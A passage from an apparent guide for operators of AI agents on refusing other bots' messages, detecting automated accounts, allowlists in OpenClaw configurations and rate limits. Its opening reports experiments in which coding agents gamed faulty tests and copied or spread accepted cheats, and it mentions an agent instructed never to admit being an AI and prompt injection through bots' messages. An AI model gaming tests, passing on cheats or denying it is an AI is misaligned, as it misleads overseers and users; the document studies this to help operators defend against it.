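In the first round, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Operators can easily write such a sentence by accident, for instance by telling an agent that a ticket counts as solved once the customer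 stops replying.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round, and none of the code was labelled. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

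Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But this is a poor basis for an operator to choose a provider. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of code from an agent that had learned to cheat during training. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied one kind of cheat in 52 to 85 per cent of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 per cent. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in 25 per cent of cases after seeing ten examples.

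Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating continues once the original cheat is gone. They arranged agents in a chain, where each saw only the passing code of the agent before it. Across all tasks, correct solutions gradually replaced the cheats. But on hard tasks, where correct solutions were scarce, cheating continued in several chains among agents that had never seen the original source. In some chains it increased as the copied code gained more persuasive comments claiming the cheat was legitimate. If an operator blocks the first offender late, other agents may therefore already be passing on the cheat.

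### Why rejecting a cheat protected little

Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it, which suggests that agents did not copy cheats only because the system had accepted them. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat and the reviewer's verdict in the record, and 59 of 172 agents (34 per cent) still cheated.

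Vaid offers two compatible explanations. One is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The other is that the cheat gives them a method, since every correct solution failed the faulty test and the cheat was the only code in the record that passed. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the working code visible. Consistent with this, when Vaid removed the labels but left the code, 74 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels.

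A warning from an honest agent worked better, provided it came early. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Refusing a message and hiding it

By default, OpenClaw keeps the messages it refuses and shows them to the model later, so the model can still see how a blocked bot behaves. Vaid's agents were in a similar position because they saw a cheat that the system had rejected. This similarity suggests that an operator who blocks a bot for bad conduct should also keep its messages out of the agent's context.

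That is an inference that Vaid did not test. The experiments compared agents that saw a cheat with agents that did not, and varied the label on the cheat. They did not test removing a rejected cheat from the record, which Vaid lists as a question for future research. They used programming tasks with a faulty test, and the cheats came from teammates. An agent may be less inclined to imitate a stranger's bot on Discord, particularly if the bot's conduct doesn't help with the agent's own task. The case for hiding messages is stronger for prompt injection and doesn't depend on these experiments, since a model can't follow an instruction it never reads.

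Starting a new session may help if the agent has already seen the bad conduct. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Removing the old context removed most of the effect, although the memory study by Zhang and colleagues shows that notes can pass on other kinds of harm.

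Besides leaving gaps in the conversation, hiding messages can keep an agent from seeing useful warnings. Warnings from other agents reduced cheating in Vaid's teams, and Zenity Labs saw other agents' warnings under attacks on Moltbook. An operator who hides everything other agents write will hide such warnings too. Hiding only the blocked account's messages keeps the warnings but leaves the agent exposed to any account the operator hasn't yet identified as a problem.

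## Telling which accounts are automated

The operator's software has to recognise which accounts are agents before it can refuse their messages or keep them out of its own agent's context. Most available signals show only that an account is automated, so they can't distinguish an AI agent from a program that posts the weather. The account's owner controls some of these signals, and those are of little use when the owner wants to hide that the account is automated.

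### Flags that the platform sets

The strongest signal is a bot flag set by the platform's server. Discord gives the other company's bot a token, a secret sign-in key separate from any person's login. The bot's messages then include the flag, a field that Discord defines as "whether the user belongs to an OAuth2 application", meaning a program registered with Discord. The company can't remove the flag by editing the bot's profile or telling the model to write like a person.

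OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* lists the fields its gateway reads to identify bots on Slack, Telegram, Google Chat, Mattermost and Feishu. Matrix, an open chat network, has no such field. The gateway recognises only the Matrix bot accounts listed in its own configuration, so it can't distinguish a stranger's bot from a person.

The flag doesn't identify agents that run through ordinary user accounts, as OpenClaw does on WhatsApp, so the operator's rule misses them even if their owners aren't trying to hide anything.

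Telegram also does not always identify a bot as the author of its messages. A channel's posts can appear under the channel's name instead of the author's, and group administrators can post anonymously. Posts that Telegram forwards from a channel to its linked group do not identify a bot as the author either. OpenClaw warns that its loop protection does not cover two bots that post only in a channel's name.

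Even a correct flag can mislead the operator, because some bots are bridges, which copy people's posts from one network to another. An account that blocks a bridge stops seeing posts from everyone who writes through it.

### Labels that the owner chooses

On several social networks, an account's owner decides whether to mark it as automated. Bluesky added a label for this to its app in March 2026, and it appears on the account's profile and posts (Bluesky Directory's *Issue 70* (2026)). AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, a guide for developers on Bluesky's network, recommends the label as a best practice and supplies code that writes "bot" into the profile. On Mastodon, the owner ticks a box marked "This is an automated account". Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes ticking it as a matter of politeness.

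X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry the "Automated" label, name its operator in its bio and link to an account that a person manages. AI-generated replies need X's approval in advance. According to X's *About automated account labels*, owners have to turn the label on themselves, which publicly links the bot to their own account. Someone can evade these requirements by having an agent use X through a web browser as a person would, but X punishes that with permanent suspension.

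On Reddit, developers register their automated accounts to receive an "[App]" label, which has appeared on account profiles since 31 March 2026 (Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026)).

There is little evidence on how many owners label their agents where labelling is voluntary. In May 2026, astral100, an AI agent that writes about other agents on Bluesky, reported that roughly 59 per cent of the agents it had tracked were labelled. It didn't explain how it had chosen them, and hidden agents are the hardest to track, so the true share is probably lower. astral100 discloses that it is developing a rival labelling system based on behaviour, which gives it an interest in finding the current system inadequate.

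In an earlier post, astral100 reports that a Bluesky user asked three undisclosed bots to label themselves. One did so within hours. The other two stayed unlabeled, and one of them was posting about 142 replies a day. Three accounts are too few to estimate how often bots comply, but the result fits the expectation that owners who gain from having their bots pass as human won't disclose them voluntarily.

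Even an honest owner may not use the label. astral100 found an unlabeled account whose bio called it an autonomous bot. Software that checks only the label would miss it. Another account had the label and posted formulaic art criticism every two minutes. Labels help an operator who wants to refuse all bots, but refusing only bad ones requires other information.

AT Protocol's *Labels* allows people other than an account's owner to label it, so a volunteer could mark a bot if its owner refuses to. The operator would then rely on the volunteer's judgement.

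An owner may also hesitate to label an agent because a label attracts attention. astral100 reports that Bluesky suspended a clearly labelled question-and-answer bot on its first day at a conference, and later restored it. Bluesky gave no reason, so the label may have had nothing to do with it. Seksbotsters' *Building the First Injection-Safe Social Platform for AI Agents* describes a planned forum that would reward the label. Accounts with the setting "Treat me as an AI" would not see posts that users had flagged as possible prompt injections. This would give agents' owners a reason to keep the setting on, but it would be on by default for everyone, so other operators could not use it to tell agents from people.

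### Marking works only if the other side checks

Email had this problem long before AI agents. Two automatic responders, such as holiday notices, can answer each other for as long as both are running. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 3834, addresses this with two rules:

- An automatic reply should identify itself in its header, the part of an email that software reads, with a field called Auto-Submitted.
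- A responder should not answer a message that has this field, unless the field's value is "no".

A responder "MUST NOT blindly send a response for every message received". The 1993 standard for Internet Relay Chat, an early chat system, similarly forbids programs from automatically answering a type of message called NOTICE.

Moore's standard does not cover instant messaging, but an agent that answers its operator's email fits the definition of a responder well, so the operator can apply both rules directly. The standard also addresses a problem like the one with Bluesky bios. It allows a reply to begin its subject line with "Auto:" for human readers, but recommends that software not treat that word as proof that a message is automatic.

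The rules to mark automated messages and to check for marks work only when one side marks and the other checks. An operator whose agent does both can end a loop with another company's bot if that bot does either one. If the bot does neither, the operator's compliance makes no difference.

Developers can easily remember to label their own agent as a bot but forget to check other accounts for the label. For example, the sample agent in AT Protocol's guide labels itself but answers each new mention without checking whether the sender is also labeled.

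Moore also recommended sending a holiday notice to the same sender no more than once every several days, with seven days as the default. This limit works even if the sender is a program that ignores every mark identifying a message as automated.

### Lists that operators keep

Where flags and labels are missing, an operator can keep a list of accounts that have turned out to be bots. The agent void, which has posted on Bluesky since 2025, had such a list in its memory. These lists can become untidy. The 2025 copy of void's memory in *Update void* has 31 entries for 19 accounts, two of which appear five times each. One of those two accounts is a bot that the list describes as "prone to conversational loops". Some entries do not describe bots. One concerns a user's hate speech, and another an account that other users had called low quality.

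Void's instructions allowed only its administrator, Cameron Pfiffer, to change the list, but another instruction in the same memory told void itself to add persistently looping accounts to a section of it. One entry was based on a complaint from another user. If an agent can edit its own list, strangers may be able to get an account added by complaining, so keeping the list in a file the agent can't write to is safer.

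Void's code collected the handles (account names) of everyone in a thread and compared them with the list. If any matched, void was to answer only a random 10 per cent of the time. By the calculation used earlier for reply loops, an exchange that a listed bot starts would then average about 1.2 messages, even if the bot always answers. But a single listed bot made the whole thread count as a bot thread, so a person in it could go unanswered too.

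Void's developer found that the check was treating most ordinary users as bots and skipping 90 per cent of their messages, and switched it off while looking for the cause. Unlike a wrong entry on a list, which affects one account, a fault in the code that reads the list can affect everyone.

The project later moved to a simpler arrangement. Its description, *void*, describes a text file of handles that the agent answers 10 per cent of the time by default, though each handle can have its own rate. A similar file for X is meant to prevent excessive exchanges with AI bots such as Grok (*CLAUDE.md*). The X file lists numerical user IDs, which is better than listing handles because a Bluesky account's owner can get off the list by changing the handle.

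A list of automated accounts is accurate about the accounts its maintainer has examined, but it can't help with an account's first message. It would also go out of date quickly on Moltbook, where many accounts are short-lived.

### Inferring automation from behaviour

The remaining option is to look for traces that software leaves in an account's activity. Bluesky's data is public, and a user called surfdude29 downloaded the full history of two unlabelled accounts. astral100 reports that 58 per cent of the first account's 3,265 posts followed the same sequence of a like, a follow and a reply, all within one second. The second account tended to post six to ten seconds after the full minute, as you would expect if a timer started the model and it took a few seconds to write. It also posted between two and four in the morning in the time zone where it claimed to live.

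An owner can remove these traces. *Cloudseeding*, a toolkit for connecting agents to Bluesky, has settings for a wake time, a sleep time and a time zone. The settings may have innocent purposes, but an agent that uses them will no longer post through the night. Random delays would make the other patterns harder to detect.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the largest attempt to use timing on Moltbook to separate agents that post on their own schedule from agents whose owners tell them when to post. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an account's posts by the mean, and counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as prompted by a person. The calculation requires at least three posts, and only 7,807 of 22,020 agents had made that many. Of these, 26.5 per cent looked autonomous, 36.8 per cent looked prompted and 36.7 per cent fell in between.

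A simple model shows why the middle group is so large. Suppose nobody prompts an agent, and it posts with probability q at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before. The ratio is then

√(1 − q).

An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four has a ratio of about 0.87, well inside the ambiguous range, and would have to post at more than three in four to fall below 0.5. Very regular posting is therefore good evidence of a timer, but an agent that often decides not to post won't post at regular intervals.

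Li found some support for the method after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Other checks gave only weak support, with a correlation of only 0.17 between timing and signs of human influence in the text. Both of Li's groups are agents, so the study doesn't provide a detection rate for an operator trying to tell agents from people on Discord.

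Asking an account whether it is automated is easy but unreliable. In 2025, the instructions for the AI agent void included the line "Never state that you are an AI", although the project was open about void being one. An agent with such an instruction may deny being an AI even if its owner discloses it elsewhere.

All of these methods except asking need a history of posts, so they can identify an agent that has been in a channel for weeks but not one that has just arrived.

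### What detection errors cost

Suppose an operator applies a detector to 10,000 accounts, of which agents run 2,000 and people run 8,000. The detector catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the people. If the operator blocks every flagged account, it will block 1,800 agents and 400 people, and miss 200 agents.

About 82 per cent of the blocked accounts are then agents, but that share depends heavily on how many agents there were to begin with:

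| Share automated | Agents blocked | People blocked | Agents missed | Agents among blocked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 50 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 82% |
| 80% | 7,200 | 100 | 800 | 99% |

The same detector is useful on a forum full of bots but harmful in a customer channel where one account in a hundred is automated, because there it blocks more than five customers for every agent. The operator therefore needs a rough estimate of what share of accounts are agents before choosing a detector, and a developer's accuracy figure cannot replace that estimate.

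Checking labels first reduces the number of agents missed but not the number of people wrongly blocked. If 59 per cent of the 2,000 agents label themselves, the operator can block those 1,180 without a detector. Of the other 820, the detector catches 738 and misses 82, down from 200 without the label check. It still blocks 400 people, who now make up 35 per cent of the accounts it flags.

This also assumes, optimistically, that the detector works as well on unlabelled agents as on labelled ones. Some of their owners are trying to evade detection, so the agents it misses are likely to be worse than average. In doubtful cases, the operator can choose something milder than a block. For example, Void's practice of answering one time in ten would frustrate a wrongly flagged person but would not shut them out completely.

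### One owner behind many accounts

Even a perfect detector of automated accounts would not identify the people behind them. When the forum Moltbook launched, an owner claimed an agent by posting a verification message from an X account. This showed that somebody controlled the X account, but one person could still claim many agents. Li reports that the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each.

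Blocking one Moltbook account would therefore leave its owner with 87 others on average, though a few owners probably have thousands of agents and many have one or two. An owner who needed more could register them with a short program, because the forum did not limit how fast anyone could register agents. The X accounts were not much of an obstacle either. Between 18 and 29 per cent of agents, depending on how regularly they posted, belonged to X accounts with no followers, which Li treats as a sign of disposable accounts.

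Ownership also did not prove who had written a post. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that the database Wiz found unsecured also let people post as any agent.

An identity scheme for agents would have to link each account to a responsible person or company in a way other operators' software can check. Existing attempts rely mostly on what owners declare. X's label links a bot to its manager's account, and *Cloudseeding* has optional settings for a responsible party and a disclosure page. astral100 mentions a proposal to add an agent declaration to Bluesky's underlying protocol, but acknowledges that this would not prevent deception.

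Reddit plans to verify that users are human without asking who they are. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that the company is still considering how to do this. Such a check could make it harder to create accounts in bulk, but a person who passed it could still hand the account to an agent.

An operator who deals with only a few other agents can avoid most of these difficulties by phoning or emailing the other company to ask for its bot's account ID.

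## Deciding which agents may start a turn

Once the operator has the account ID of the other company's bot, the gateway can apply an admission rule to that bot. The rule can refuse every bot, refuse only a few named ones, or do something in between. Stricter rules protect the agent better but cut off contact that the operator may want.

### From refusing every bot to refusing a few

Under the strictest rule, the agent ignores every account that carries a bot flag. A flagged bot then can't draw the agent into a reply loop or deliver a prompt injection by writing to it directly. Agents that use ordinary user accounts can still reach it. The rule also blocks harmless automated messages, such as a courier's delivery notices or a monitoring system's alarms, and sometimes messages from people. On Discord, for example, a service called PluralKit reposts its users' messages under names they choose.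 According to *Discord*, a June 2026 page of OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw's gateway can look up the person behind such a message. If the lookup fails, the gateway treats the message as a bot's and drops it unless the operator has fully allowed bots.

An allowlist suits an agent that works with a few known partners. It also works against owners with many accounts, because a new account isn't on the list. In the earlier example of a channel with ten agents, an operator who admits two of the other nine would cut the agent's turns by about three quarters if all nine post equally often. However, the admitted partners can still get into a loop with the agent or pass on an injection from someone else. An allowlist also refuses every first contact, so a new supplier's bot gets no answer until the operator hears about it some other way and adds it.

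If other bots can start a turn only by mentioning the agent, it stays out of conversations that don't concern it. In a channel where bots post status reports all day, this prevents most accidental turns. The rule does little to stop an attacker, who only has to mention the agent. It may not end a loop either, because on Discord a reply counts as a mention. The agent also misses messages that mention nobody, and some of these may be important. For example, a monitoring program that announces a server failure usually has no setting for mentioning somebody else's agent.

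A platform can also require both sides to opt in, so that no bot can write to the agent unless the operator has agreed to contact with bots. But the opt-in may be a single setting for all bots. If the operator turns it on to hear from a courier's bot, any other bot whose owner has opted in can write too, and an attacker would have opted in. Two bots that have opted in can still get stuck replying to each other endlessly. The requirement also blocks bots whose owners never found the setting.

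The loosest rule lets every account start a turn except those on a blocklist. The trading agent Bankr took this approach when it blocked Grok. Blocking stops a known nuisance and excludes almost no useful contact, but it can't stop an account's first message, and a blocked owner can continue from a second account. On a forum like Moltbook, where the average owner had dozens of agents, a blocklist would never be complete.

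### OpenClaw's setting for bots

OpenClaw controls bots on Discord, Slack and several other services with a setting named `allowBots`, which has three values:

- With `false`, a bot's message never starts a turn.
- With `"mentions"`, a bot's message can start a turn only if it mentions the agent.
- With `true`, bots go through the same checks as people.

The last two values differ mainly in channels where the operator has turned off the general mention check so that people can talk to the agent without mentioning it. There, `true` lets the agent answer everything a bot posts, while `"mentions"` still requires bots to mention it. The June documentation recommends `"mentions"` over `true` to avoid loops.

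OpenClaw's default for accepting bots changed during 2026. In May, OpenClaw described accepting bots as an option operators had to enable, and in June the Discord page still said that the software ignored them by default. By late November, OpenClaw accepted bots by default on Discord, Mattermost and Slack, subject to the usual mention and sender checks. The documentation gives no reason for the change. The developers may have worried less about loops because the software already limited rapid exchanges between two bots.

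An operator who set up an agent in the spring and never touched `allowBots` may therefore find, after an update, that bots can start turns. If the operator listed a Discord server but no individual senders, any bot on that server that can post in the agent's channels can now start a turn by mentioning the agent. If the operator listed only certain people as senders, bots still can't start turns. Setting `allowBots: false` explicitly keeps bots out whatever the default is.

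OpenClaw has no `allowBots` setting for Telegram, and it applies the same sender checks to bots as to people. An operator who opens a Telegram group to all senders therefore opens it to bots. To keep bots out, the operator has to list the allowed accounts by numerical ID.

#### What counts as a mention

A message can pass the mention check without using the platform's own mention feature, because OpenClaw also looks for text patterns. If the operator hasn't set any patterns, OpenClaw derives them from the agent's name and emoji, so a message about "Scout" may count as a mention of an agent called Scout. An operator can prevent this by setting an empty list of patterns or by turning the patterns off in particular channels. An unusual agent name also makes accidental matches less likely.

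Replies are harder to exclude on Discord, except in threads that the agent created. In those threads, the operator can use the setting `requireMentionInBotThreads` to require a mention, so a reply alone no longer starts a turn. An exchange with another agent then stops as soon as that agent leaves out the mention. The setting doesn't apply to threads that someone else created, even if the agent has answered in them.

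### Admitting two partners and no others

Suppose the agent should work with two partners, the courier's bot and a warehouse's bot, and with no other agents. The operator also wants to use it in the same Discord channel. Combining the settings that OpenClaw documents gives the following configuration, where the words in capitals stand for numerical IDs:

```json5
{
  channels: {
    discord: {
      groupPolicy: "allowlist",
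      allowBots: "mentions",
      contextVisibility: "allowlist",
      configWrites: false,
      mentionAliases: {
        Courier: "COURIER_ID",
        Warehouse: "WAREHOUSE_ID",
      },
      guilds: {
        "SERVER_ID": {
          requireMention: true,
          requireMentionInBotThreads: true,
          users: ["OPERATOR_ID", "COURIER_ID", "WAREHOUSE_ID"],
          channels: {
            "CHANNEL_ID": { enabled: true },
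          },
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

When the courier's bot mentions the agent and reports a late parcel, the gateway starts a turn because the server, channel and sender are all listed. If a third bot posts the same words, it fails only the sender check, so the gateway refuses it. If the courier's bot posts without mentioning the agent, the gateway doesn't start a turn.

The gateway needs both `allowBots: "mentions"` and the list of users. Without the list, any bot in the channel could start a turn. If `allowBots` were `false`, the gateway would refuse even the two partners on the list.

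The list also applies to people, so as written, the agent ignores the operator's colleagues. The operator can add their IDs or list a Discord role that they hold. OpenClaw admits any sender who matches either the user list or the role list, so it will also admit a bot with that role. Anyone who can assign roles on the server can then add bots to the allowlist, probably without knowing it.

The list should contain IDs, not names, because any account can use the name "Courier". OpenClaw doesn't match names unless the operator turns on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously", and its security audit warns about names in the list. The line `configWrites: false` prevents people from changing the configuration with a Discord command.

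The aliases are for messages the agent sends to its partners. If the partners' operators also require mentions, the agent has to write one that Discord recognises, which contains the partner account's ID. "@Courier" is only plain text when the model writes it, but the alias lets the gateway convert it into a proper mention. The partners' operators also have to admit the agent, so it makes sense to exchange IDs during the same phone call.

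Direct messages need separate attention because the user list in this configuration covers only the server. By default, OpenClaw answers a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code, valid for an hour, and the sender can't reach the agent until the operator approves the code. The operator shouldn't approve the partners this way. Each server channel has its own session, but direct messages share the agent's main session by default, so a partner admitted by direct message would be writing into the operator's private conversation. The gateway also loads the agent's long-term memory file in that session, which it doesn't do automatically in server channels.

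The operator should then test the rule with a bot that isn't on the list, and repeat the test after major updates.

### What a refused bot can still put into the context

The third bot's messages stay in the channel even if the agent refuses to let it start a turn. On Discord, OpenClaw by default gives the model up to 20 earlier messages as context. If the third bot posts 20 messages before the operator next mentions the agent, the model may receive only those and none of the messages people wrote.

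The line `contextVisibility: "allowlist"` in the configuration limits such material to listed senders. This suits an agent with two partners better than the less strict `"allowlist_quote"`, which would let the courier's bot bring the third bot's text into the context just by replying to it.

Text can still get past the filter in several ways:

- The model may fetch it. OpenClaw's Discord tools include reading and searching messages, both available by default, while the filter covers only what the gateway adds to a turn. If the operator asks what happened in the channel overnight, the model may look up the history and read the third bot's posts there.
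- A partner may repeat it. If the courier's bot summarises the third bot's message in its own words, the sender of the summary is on the list.
- Somebody may put it in the channel's topic, the short description at the top. OpenClaw adds the topic to the context, labelled as untrusted. A bot needs permission to edit the channel to do this, and most bots have no reason to have it.

The filter can also contain errors. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.2 did not filter Slack threads by sender. When a listed person replied in a thread, messages from unlisted accounts could enter the context along with the reply. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10, but an operator who had configured the allowlist correctly would have had no reason to suspect it. OpenClaw's Discord documentation warns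 that its allowlists are "not a full supplemental-context redaction boundary", meaning that operators shouldn't rely on them to keep text from the model.

Switching to another product doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's *When Claude responds* explains that in Slack, Claude reads messages from other apps and bots as channel context, though it replies to only some of them.

The operator can use Discord's permissions to separate the agent from other bots more firmly. If only the agent, its two partners and the operator can post in a channel, and the agent's account can't view any other channel, the model can't read messages from any other bot on the server. However, the agent also can't help anyone in the server's other channels.

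### Rules that platforms apply

#### Telegram

Telegram long kept bots from seeing each other's messages. That is still the normal state, but Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* describes exceptions for bots whose owners turn on a setting called Bot-to-Bot Communication Mode. Who has to turn it on depends on the kind of chat:

| Kind of chat | Who must turn the mode on | What else the message needs |
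|---|---|---|
| Group | At least one of the two bots | A command addressed to the receiving bot, or a direct reply to it |
| Private chat | Both bots | Nothing |
| Chat of a business account | The sending bot | The account's owner has given the sending bot access to the chat |

Only private chats require both sides to agree. If one side has not, Telegram returns an error to the sender. In a group, the operator cannot block the other company's bot by leaving the mode off, because that company can turn the mode on for its bot and reach the operator's agent with a reply.

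Turning the mode on also lets the agent receive group messages from bots that don't address it, if the agent is an administrator of the group or its owner has turned off Group Privacy Mode, which normally limits a bot to messages relevant to it. Operators often make a bot an administrator for unrelated reasons, such as deleting spam.

A business can connect a bot to its Telegram account to handle its chats. If one of those chats is with the operator's agent, the bot can write to the agent without the operator's consent.

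Telegram's conditions also do little to prevent loops in groups. If two bots reply directly to each other, each reply meets the condition for delivery to the other bot. Telegram warns developers about infinite loops and leaves it to them to end the exchange.

#### X

X's main restriction on what automated accounts may send dates from 23 February 2026, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese version of its developer change log. An account that replies through X's API may answer a post only if the post's author has "summoned" it by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts. The rule applies to customers on self-serve plans but not to Enterprise customers. X introduced it to reduce low-quality automated replies and described it as a response to spam generated by language models.

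This rule lets the operator control some automated replies through what the agent posts. Another company's bot on a self-serve plan can't reply to the agent's post unless the agent has mentioned or quoted the bot, so an agent that never mentions other bots will receive few automated replies from such plans. The bot could still mention the agent in a new post, but X restricted automated mentions and quotes at the same time as replies, and in April it removed quoting through the interface from self-serve plans.

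Other rules apply to Enterprise customers too. X allows automated accounts to reply only after a user has engaged with them, and only once per interaction. They must also stop when a user asks them to, so an operator whose agent is stuck in a loop with another bot can try having the agent's account post the word "stop". This works only if the bot's developer followed the rule. Posting is too cheap to prevent a loop, since a summoned reply costs $0.01 and 1,000 replies would cost the two operators $10 between them.

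#### GitHub

On GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, an event such as a new comment can start a workflow, which is a series of automatic steps. If a workflow runs an agent on every new comment and the agent replies with a comment, that reply could start the workflow again.

GitHub prevents this through the sign-in token it issues to each workflow run. Events that the workflow causes with that token do not start new runs, except for two kinds that developers use to start a workflow on purpose. GitHub therefore doesn't need to recognise bots or read what they write. But if a developer gives the workflow a different token, such as a personal one, the events it causes can start new runs. Developers sometimes do this so that one workflow can start another, but it also means that two agents posting with such tokens can trigger each other.

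Anthropic's GitHub action, a ready-made component that runs Claude in a workflow, therefore has its own check. Its `allowed_bots` setting is empty by default, so no bot can trigger Claude, which is the opposite of OpenClaw's current default on Discord. The developer can list particular bots or enter an asterisk to admit all of them. On a public repository, where strangers can open issues and comment, the asterisk would admit any bot that can cause an event that triggers the workflow.

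#### Wikipedia and Discourse

Wikipedia editors can put a template on a page to exclude bots from editing it. The template `{{nobots}}` excludes all bots, `{{bots|deny=ExampleBot}}` excludes one bot, and `{{bots|allow=ExampleBot}}` excludes all bots except one. Wikipedia's software does not enforce these templates, so they only stop bots whose developers have programmed them to check for the template before editing. The templates also restrict only editing, so an excluded agent can still read the page, including anything another agent has written on it.

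Discourse, a company that makes forum software, has a stricter rule for its own forum, but it depends just as much on cooperation. The forum's `llms.txt`, a file of guidance for language models, bars all automated accounts from signing up or posting. A participant in the forum thread *Discourse integration with Openclaw bot* quotes the policy to a developer who had connected OpenClaw to Discourse, and asks whether the developer's skill tells the agent to read the file before doing anything. If it doesn't, the agent won't learn of the rule from the file.

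### The dispute over blocking by default

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) favors rate limits over blanket blocking of agents, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts restrictions only if they are proportional. Platforms that exclude agents respond that they have to deal with spam and that volunteers spend their time cleaning up.

Rate limits work well when the harm grows with the number of messages, as with server load or a reply loop. A reasonable limit has almost no effect on a well-behaved agent, and nobody has to decide in advance which agents are good. Rate limits work poorly when a person has to spend time checking each message, or when a single message can do the damage, as an injection can.

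Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that edited the encyclopedia in 2026, is a useful test of these positions. A limit on each account's edits can't cap the total when anyone can add another account, and generating an edit takes an agent far less effort than checking it takes a person. If an agent makes ten substantial edits a day and a volunteer needs 15 minutes to check each one, the checking takes two and a half hours a day. A limit of two edits a day would cut this to half an hour, which seems tolerable, but a hundred agents each making two edits a day would create 50 hours of checking a day.

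The volunteers can't save much of this time by checking only the bad edits, because they have to read an edit to find out whether it is bad. Language models make bad edits harder to spot because they write fluently even when the facts are wrong. Wikipedia's older bots were easier to supervise. When Addbot deleted links that had become redundant, editors could judge the job as a whole, and one decision covered more than a hundred thousand edits.

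A ban looks less proportional if the agent's edits are mostly good, since readers lose those too. A milder measure might have been to let the agent only suggest changes on discussion pages. That would protect the articles but do less to reduce volunteers' work, since they would still have to read the suggestions.

Wikipedia's general rule is also less strict than a ban on one account may suggest. A bot's operator must describe its task and get approval before it edits, and Wikipedia has admitted many bots under this allowlist. That makes the rule easier to defend as proportional than Discourse's restriction, which has no route to admission. However, the approval process suits bots with one defined job. The operator of a general-purpose agent, which chooses its own articles and writes whatever seems useful, can hardly describe in advance what it will do. The operator could apply for one narrow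 task at a time, but would give up much of what makes the agent different from an ordinary bot.

On balance, the platform has the stronger case, because the volunteers did not ask for the work, a rate limit would not reliably contain it, and bots whose work the volunteers can check can still seek approval. The argument from volunteers' time mostly doesn't apply where no one has to check the posts, as on a forum built for agents, so it doesn't justify excluding agents from every platform.

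#### A platform's exclusion and an operator's refusal

If an operator decides that an agent shouldn't answer other agents, each of them loses one correspondent and can still write to everyone else. A Wikipedia ban takes away more, because the banned account can no longer edit a site that everyone uses. People are free not to answer strangers, and the operator also pays for every turn. The arguments against blanket blocking are therefore much weaker when an operator refuses other agents, and the operator doesn't owe them a reason.

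An important exception is a company whose agent is the only way to reach its customer service. If it refuses all bots, it also turns away customers who have an agent write for them. The company can reduce this problem by giving refused senders another way to get in touch, such as a form or a person's email address. It can send these details once to each refused account in a fixed notice, provided that no model has to write it.

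The operator has to decide whom the agent answers and, separately, check the rules of each platform where it writes. TomWikiAssist's ban doesn't stop it from writing to the operator's agent on another service if its owner gives it an account there. Admitting every bot on Discord doesn't give the operator permission to let the agent post on Discourse's forum.

For the agent's own admission rule, the operator can compare what unknown bots bring in with what they might cost. Suppose that admitting them brings 50 useful enquiries a month, worth $4 each, or $200 in total. Suppose also that the chance of the agent obeying at least one injection in a month is 7.5 per cent, as in one of the earlier examples. Admitting them then pays only if such an incident would cost less than

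$200 / 0.075 ≈ $2,700.

An agent that can only look up opening hours is unlikely to cause that much damage, but one that can spend money or read private files easily could. The 7.5 per cent is only an assumption, but a rough figure is enough when the possible loss is either close to nothing or the contents of a bank account.

Refusing unknown bots is therefore the better default for an agent with access to anything valuable, with an allowlist for the partners it needs. An agent that serves the public and has few tools can reasonably admit bots that mention it. OpenClaw's new default applies this looser rule to both kinds of agent unless the operator restricts senders or changes the setting.

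## Setting rate limits and stopping loops

An admission rule controls which bots may start a turn, but not how many turns they may start. If the courier's bot is on the operator's list and gets into a reply loop with the agent, the gateway will admit every message from the bot unless a rate limit stops the loop.

### What to count

| Unit | What the count misses |
|---|---|
| Messages | Turns in which the model runs but stays silent, and the difference between a short reply and a long one |
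| Turns | How much the model reads and how many tools it calls during a turn |
| Tokens | Charges for paid tools, and discounts for cached text |
| Money | The turn in progress, whose cost the operator learns only afterwards |

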